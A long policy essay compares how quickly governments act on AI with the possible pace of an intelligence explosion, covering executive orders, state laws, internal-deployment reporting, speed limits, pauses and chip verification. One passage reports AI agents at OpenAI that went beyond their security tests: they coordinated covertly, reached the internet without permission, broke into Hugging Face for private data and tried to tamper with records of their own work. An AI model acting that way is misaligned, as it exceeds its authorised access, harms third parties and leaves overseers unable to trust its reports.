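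Later steps took longer. By 17 April, the Treasury and other agencies were seeking their own access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the event. Newsday reports that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead in AI. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the main change was a cut in the government review period from 90 days to 30.

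The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 30 days to act on the government's own computer defences and 60 days to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government powerful models before releasing them. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Any regulation would have to come from Congress, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

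Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People who attended briefings told Axios that it excludes openly released models and does not clearly define which closed ones count as state of the art. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and who had access to it. Using 1 August as the date it took effect therefore probably understates how long the government took to respond.

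AI companies did not wait for the framework. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's June safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the series. In late September the White House announced a further executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

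### Three paces of progress

The table multiplies each of these delays by the pace of AI progress to show how far AI would advance in the meantime. It uses today's pace and the two faster ones that Davidson and Houlden modelled, in which three or ten years of progress happen in one year.

| Response | Progress at today's pace | At three years in one | At ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entry ban, COVID-19 | 1 month | 3 months | 11 months |
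| Three-month emergency order | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| US framework after Mythos Preview | 4 months | 11 months | 3.2 years |
| EU postponement of its AI rules | 8 months | 2.1 years | 6.8 years |
| California's SB 53 | 1.9 years | 5.7 years | 19 years |
| Three-year law | 3 years | 9 years | 30 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 6.6 years | 20 years | 66 years |

At ten times today's pace, AI would progress nearly as much in the three months it takes to issue an emergency order as it now does in the three years it takes to pass a law. Ordinary legislation does not keep up with AI especially well now, and governments would have to treat every decision about AI as an emergency just to do about as well.

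The largest figures are implausible if taken literally. At recent rates, thirty years of progress would mean about thirty tenfold gains in effective compute. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, all of these gains would have to come from better software, and the highest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's model allows only sixteen. So an intelligence explosion would probably run out of improvements long before a law three years in the making took effect. Legislators could then regulate its results but not influence how it unfolded.

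### What makes a response fast

All three responses that took less than four months used powers the government already had. A 1952 US immigration law lets the president bar foreigners from entering. In England, a 1984 public health law let ministers bring the lockdown into force before Parliament voted on it. The order after Mythos Preview relied on the president's authority over federal agencies. The October 2022 chip rule could also take effect quickly because a 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual public consultation.

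Using an existing power saves time because legislators have already decided who may use it and for what, but those limits also restrict what a government can do quickly. The president could order agencies to improve their own defences within 30 days, but only invited AI companies to take part. The trade-off seems general, since the binding AI laws in the table all took at least 22 months.

A visible trigger helps too, because people stop arguing about whether a problem exists. On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Britain confirmed its first cases a month later, but England didn't lock down for another eight weeks. Ministers had the legal power to do so throughout, and spent most of the time deciding whether the evidence justified it. Evidence about AI will probably be harder to interpret than a rising number of hospital patients,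 as METR's wide range for the acceleration at Anthropic suggests.

How long a decision takes also depends on how many parties can block it. The INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, needed the agreement of only two governments, but either could stop the process. The Soviet Union began deploying its SS-20 missiles in 1976, and talks on such weapons opened in 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, and the two leaders did not sign the treaty until December 1987.

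New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, took only 22 months from the decision to negotiate to its entry into force in February 2011. By then the United States and Russia had 15 years' experience of inspecting each other under an earlier treaty. Governments that want a fast agreement on AI would have to do much of the equivalent work on inspections in advance.

Even a decision that needs only one person's approval can stall. The American order on AI was delayed for 12 days after its ceremony was cancelled, and the revised version had a shorter review period.

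### Internal use delays noticing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview itself, so the problem was already in the news when the US government's 116 days began. An acceleration inside a company might take much longer to notice. METR published its findings sixteen weeks after the date of the Anthropic models it assessed. If noticing an acceleration took that long and the government then moved as fast as it did after Mythos Preview, the whole response would take seven and a half months. At the tenfold pace, AI would make more than six years of progress in that time.

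The delay arises because companies use their best models for their own research before releasing them. Once a model is released, customers complain about it, researchers test it, competitors study it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such outside evidence, so regulators know only what the company tells them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before testing drugs on people.

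In a software intelligence explosion, a company might also skip some releases. It could use each model to help build the next one, then retire it before any customer had used it. Rules that apply on release would not cover these models.

Kwon and Casper examined three sets of rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The table combines their findings with the terms of the June executive order.

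| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, though nobody has tested this | An outline of safety procedures; a detailed report only once a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, in part | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Yes, in part | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
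| Proposed federal act | Yes, but with no penalty unless the model leaves the company | Code, data and models, if officials ask |
| June 2026 executive order | Only if the company volunteers | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

The two state laws go furthest. Both require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. If a model begins as an experiment and gradually takes over more of the research, it may never be obvious when the review is due. The companies also decide which changes are large enough to report between the quarterly summaries. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change looked important enough to disclose.

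Quarterly reports would be frequent enough at today's pace of progress. If AI made ten years of progress in one, each report would cover two and a half years of progress, and officials would still need time to read it. The summaries also leave out the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials a way to check them.

Incident reports arrive much sooner, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But they cover failures, so nobody would have to report a research loop that speeds up smoothly and does exactly what the company wants. Another weakness of the federal bill is that officials can ask for a model only if they already suspect that it exists.

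The executive order covers models based on their ability to attack computer systems, so it would exclude a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking. Even for a covered model, the review period is tied to release, and by then the model may have been working on its successor for months.

### Slow adoption as a source of time

A common objection is that a legislature's pace should not be compared with the pace inside a laboratory, because most of what people fear or hope for from AI happens outside laboratories, where factories, clinical trials, customers and courts all take time.

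Moderna and US government scientists finalised the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it on 18 December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months. Trials and manufacturing took the rest, although both went unusually fast. Chan and colleagues accept that such delays, along with regulation, might keep even superhuman AI from greatly accelerating technology.

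*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay published on Substack, makes the case at greater length. In its main example, someone asks an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. AI agents hire other agents to build a data centre, mine the metals for it and construct a fusion reactor to power the mines. Nearly all the economic activity is between machines, but it is still limited by biology, property rights, power grids and people's judgements about acceptable risk. The essay also argues that AI companies need customers to justify the cost of training. If so, slow adoption could eventually slow the laboratories too.

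Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may keep human researchers even after AI can do the same work at the same cost, because of slow adoption or legal restrictions. They think political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are met.

This argument is strong for medicine, manufacturing and most jobs. Legislators probably have years to decide how to tax robots or retrain workers, even if AI improves very quickly. But the argument assumes that harms require the same slow steps as benefits, and cyberattacks do not. Once a model can find flaws in widely used software, an attacker needs only a computer and access to the model.

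Slow adoption can make this problem worse. An attack requires only one capable group to adopt the new tool, while good defence requires thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities to install the fixes. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that need help, and they are also likely to be among the slowest to change their systems.

Defenders gained time after Mythos Preview mainly because Anthropic chose to restrict access to it. That kind of delay lasts only until someone else offers a similar model. In May, openly released models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The US government also took about four months to finish its framework, which does not cover open models. In computer security the lag is longer, at six or seven months, but both American states needed much more time than that for their laws.

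Harm can also begin before an AI system is released or any customer adopts it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. The company had given roughly 1,200 of its internal agents computer-security tests to do separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

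The incident is a particular problem for the Substack essay, which explicitly assumes that AI systems remain broadly aligned and follow instructions, and concludes that there are no runaway scenarios as long as they do. That may be true, but the agents at OpenAI went beyond their assigned task, so an institution cannot simply assume that AI systems will meet this condition.

If daily life changes slowly while AI improves quickly inside a few companies, voters will see little reason for emergency measures. Slow adoption gives governments more time to prepare, but it removes the visible trigger that made them act quickly in past emergencies.

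### AI in government

If AI can speed up research, it might speed up government too. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with the early internet, arguing that courts and regulators could not have done their jobs well if they had refused to use it. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to use AI in policymaking. They also recommend writing emergency plans in advance.

The likely gain varies with the task. AI systems could summarise thousands of consultation responses, compare a bill with existing law, or look for inconsistencies in company reports. They might have helped Europe's standards bodies, whose work is largely technical drafting, but committee members would still have had to agree on the result. Better analysis might also shorten the time officials spend unsure what the evidence means, which was the longest part of the English response to COVID-19.

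AI could speed up some steps of lawmaking, but the steps it doesn't speed up limit the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose a law takes three years, with one year of research and drafting and two years of negotiation, votes and preparation by the companies it affects. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the law would take about 25 months instead of 36. If AI progress were also ten times as fast as it is now, about 21 years of progress at the current pace would still happen before the law applied.

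People have reasons to keep most of the remaining steps. AI could have redrafted the American order in seconds, but the order came late because the president objected to its contents. Opposition parties need time to find out what a bill does, and citizens need time to object. They could do some of that work faster if they had AI, but companies lobbying against a bill would have it too and could produce amendments and objections faster.

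Removing people from decisions would save more time, but Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of a state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize or keep power. A government that relied on AI would also depend on the companies that supply it. When the Treasury wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company, and both sides had to keep that dispute separate from the government's other dealings with it.

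AI is likely to help governments soonest with technical work that needs little political agreement. The June order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the fixes. AI systems can already do much of the searching and some of the repair. But a small hospital would still have to install each fix on machines it cannot easily switch off.

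## Ways to gain time, and how they depend on what drives progress

Governments can gain time by responding sooner, through reporting rules and emergency plans, or by slowing AI research, through speed limits, pauses and controls on data centres. Many of these proposals rely on chips because inspectors can count them. Those proposals will be less effective if most progress comes from better algorithms, which inspectors cannot count.

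### Reporting and emergency plans

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI companies to report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. These would include AI's share of research contributions, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and incidents involving internal systems. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders need this breakdown to estimate r more accurately.

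Ord's work on generation time suggests another figure a company could report, which is how long each model does research before its successor takes over. Suppose three of these rounds lasted 6, 4 and 2.7 months, each a third shorter than the one before. If the pattern continued, all later rounds together would take just over five months. Three rounds are weak evidence of a trend, and a company could make them hard to measure by updating its models continuously, but a regulator would at least know that the rounds were getting shorter.

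Reporting is most useful when algorithms drive progress, because there are no building sites to watch. It helps governments notice changes sooner, though it does not slow research. If METR's findings about Anthropic had come out after four weeks instead of sixteen, governments would have learned of them twelve weeks earlier. At ten times today's pace, AI would make more than two years' worth of today's progress in those twelve weeks.

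Because officials would still depend on companies to report honestly, Chan and colleagues also propose independent evaluations before a company uses a system internally, or auditors who work inside the company, as some supervisors of American banks and nuclear plants do. The strictest duties would fall on companies whose systems are best at AI research. A threshold based on training compute would be simpler, but it would miss a company that built such a system through better algorithms.

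Emergency plans save time at the next stage, when officials have to decide. Chan and colleagues want plans for mass job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. A usable plan would name the person who decides, the evidence that triggers it and the legal power it relies on, because a plan to halt research is useless if no law lets the government do so. Such plans work equally well whether computing power or new ideas drive progress.

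### Limits on how fast capabilities rise

Ord lists several possible restrictions on self-improvement, including a limit on how much capabilities may increase each month. One reason for a limit is that people learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, people lose that chance to learn.

A regulator would need some measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a limit of 1.2 points a month would hold progress near that pace. A company whose new model gained seven points would have to wait about six months before using it. The limit would have to cover use inside the company, or the company could use the model during those months to build its successor. The score is the weak point, because leading models are close to the maximum on many tests and a company could train a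 model to do badly on others.

A limit on capability applies whether the gains come from chips or algorithms, but a limit on training compute doesn't restrict gains from algorithms. Suppose a regulator wants effective compute to grow no more than threefold a year. If software improves tenfold a year, the regulator would have to cut the permitted training compute by 70% every year.

A limit on capability alone would also leave efficiency gains unrestricted. If a company made its existing AI researchers ten times cheaper to run, their test scores would stay the same, but it could run ten times as many. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency usually determined whether an explosion happened, so a speed limit would have to cover the cost of running models too.

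The most detailed proposal that includes a speed limit is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant people and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

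### Pauses and who has to join them

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expected that it would also slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would achieve much less, because it would change which company was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. If less cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

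The argument is sound but limited. It commits Anthropic to nothing until someone builds a verification system, and it lets any leading competitor veto a pause. A company four months ahead of its rivals could pause on its own for two months and still be ahead. Two months is short, but the US government took about that long to write its framework after Claude Mythos Preview.

The industry's position has since shifted. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers backed the call, according to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta still want to go at full speed, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). In December, Amodei said that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major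 countries joined, but doubted it would last. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the measures he prefers, including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation. The export controls and distillation limits would also protect Anthropic's lead.

If progress comes mainly from algorithms, a pause that stops only large training runs would still let some of it continue. AI agents could go on testing ideas on small models, and companies could apply everything they had found once the pause ended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore limits both training compute and dangerous research. In principle this would prevent such progress, but a ban on research is much harder to enforce, and much more intrusive, than a ban on large training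 runs.

### Data centres as a point of control

Limiting the supply of new chips slows progress when companies are short of compute, but has much less effect if a company already has enough chips for an intelligence explosion. A government could still restrict how that company uses its chips, because millions of automated AI researchers would need data centres to run on. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data-centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads.

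A partial restriction on chips would still leave a large AI workforce, since even a tenth of OpenAI's chips might run the equivalent of two million researchers. But those researchers would have fewer chips for their experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds in reverse, taking away 90% of the chips would stretch a one-year explosion to five years. That would be enough time to pass most of the laws described in the previous section, even though software was driving the progress.

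Governments would want proof that their rivals were doing the same. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what they might want to verify, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, and the size and speed of the computing resources. Inspectors could begin with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips could later report their locations remotely.

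Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is possible because few companies design and make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, then move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Equipment to monitor what the chips were doing would take another one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, say the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

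An auditor would have to find the chips and also distinguish agents that are improving a training algorithm from agents that are writing software for a customer. The second task is harder because both kinds of agents use the same chips in much the same way.

Some chips would stay hidden under Plan A. A LessWrong reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. By the fivefold rule, its intelligence explosion would take eleven times as long. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade.

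That reassurance depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If software improved threefold a year, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would reach the companies' earlier position in about three years. At tenfold a year, it would need only a year and a half. Plan A would slow software progress for this reason, but it would also make companies publish their new algorithms, which a secret project could read.

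### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If companies stop training more capable models but keep buying chips, they build up a hardware overhang, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the stock of chips would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the fivefold rule, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the pause, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

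A shorter pause has the same effect, but weaker. The table assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity recently did, and that an explosion starting today would take a year.

| Length of pause | Chips, compared with today | Length of the explosion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 12 months |
| 1 year | 2.6× | 6 months |
| 2 years | 6.8× | 3 months |
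| 3 years | 18× | 7 weeks |
| 5 years | 119× | 13 days |

After a one-year pause, the explosion would end 18 months from now instead of 12. People would gain six months overall but have only half as long to react once the explosion began. Such a pause would therefore help most the institutions that use it to prepare.

The jump would not happen if chip production also paused, or if governments ended the pause by gradually raising a ceiling. It would be smaller if something other than chips set the pace. If an explosion needed ten rounds of improvement and each round took at least a month, it would last at least ten months no matter how many chips had accumulated, although more chips might let each round achieve more.

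Plan A has a more drastic safeguard, called mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within reach of China, and would need regular messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same conditions. Either country could shut down or destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal.

Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time a very fast explosion could be over. The cheating country could also copy its best model elsewhere before losing the data centres. Davidson worries most that the other country would not go through with the destruction. To stop the cheating country from rebuilding, it would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, and by then these would make up most of both economies. A government seems unlikely to do this on the basis of a disputed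 sensor reading.

Davidson would rather halt hardware growth first and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still add chips later, but they would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Extra compute may also be a safer source of capability than better software, because developers can use it to run large models that reason in readable text.

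*Plan A by AI 2040*, a response on LessWrong, questions whether the speed of an intelligence explosion is a major cause of danger. It suggests that what people know about making AI safe may matter more, and that they could learn a lot during a ten-year pause. This is a fair reply about the technical risk, but a legislature still could not act in two weeks, whatever researchers had learned.

### Rivals, abuse of power and the cost of delay

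The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival will not. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries could still agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, provided each was confident that the other was also constrained. Alexander thinks China might accept Plan A because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. That tie also gives the United States a reason to refuse, and Davidson worries that China would be much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%.

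A government that can halt research can also choose who may continue. Chan and colleagues warn that it could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except a favourite. Outside auditors, a right of appeal to the courts, and published thresholds that apply to all companies would make this harder. These safeguards could not remove discretion altogether, because somebody would still have to decide whether evidence as uncertain as METR's showed that a threshold had been crossed.

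Delay would also harm people who would have to wait longer for new medicines. Alexander replies that progress under Plan A would still be extremely fast, with a cure for cancer by 2035, but this is part of the scenario, not evidence. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz is more open about how much the argument depends on superintelligence being near. He supports serious work on the plan but says that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off should oppose it. That is a good reason to prefer measures that take effect only when progress speeds up, since they would do much less harm if it never does.

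Going too slowly has risks of its own. Alexander points out that the New START treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023, expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving until a small hidden cluster is enough to train a dangerous system. An agreement therefore has perhaps a decade or two to achieve its purpose, and less if algorithms improve quickly.

### What war games can and cannot show

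Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, so that officials can practice the decisions it would require before they face them for real. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, but it used them to develop a plausible story rather than to test how people make decisions.

In another game, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe patterns from 43 games over four years. Races between players were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

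These findings fit what one would expect of real governments, but they come from the impressions of the people who ran the games. Players also face no voters, and the designers decide how fast AI improves, so a game is not evidence of how fast AI would improve in reality. To isolate the effect of time pressure, organisers could give many groups the same crisis, with six months of game time between decisions for some and two weeks for others, and compare how often the two sets of groups reached an agreement or missed a warning.

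### International proposals in late 2026

At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. However, the summit's formal declaration called mainly for investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

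UN Secretary-General António Guterres said countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, The Express Tribune reports in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that they also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants countries to use two existing UN bodies, a scientific panel and a forum in which every country has a voice.

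Producing a framework within a year is ambitious compared with past AI laws, though a framework need not be binding, but a year is a long time in an intelligence explosion. Testing and oversight would help governments notice an acceleration, but would not slow it unless countries also agreed on what to do when a system failed a test.

Other proposals go further but have no government behind them yet. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that auditors can check. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists several alternatives to a full US-Chinese deal:

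- A country could regulate its own companies first and seek an agreement later.
- Countries could limit their stocks of AI chips, as they once limited missiles.
- They could develop advanced AI in a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Better algorithms would weaken limits on chip stockpiles more than they would weaken the other measures. Members of a joint project, by contrast, would see new algorithms as they appeared, but this would not stop rivals outside the project.

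Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than rivalry. In an Associated Press-NORC poll quoted by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Governments that want the option of a slowdown can prepare before they agree on one. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that research on verification now would make later agreements cheaper and ease security concerns. If monitoring equipment takes one or two years to develop, a government that waits until AI progress accelerates to fund it will probably get it too late.
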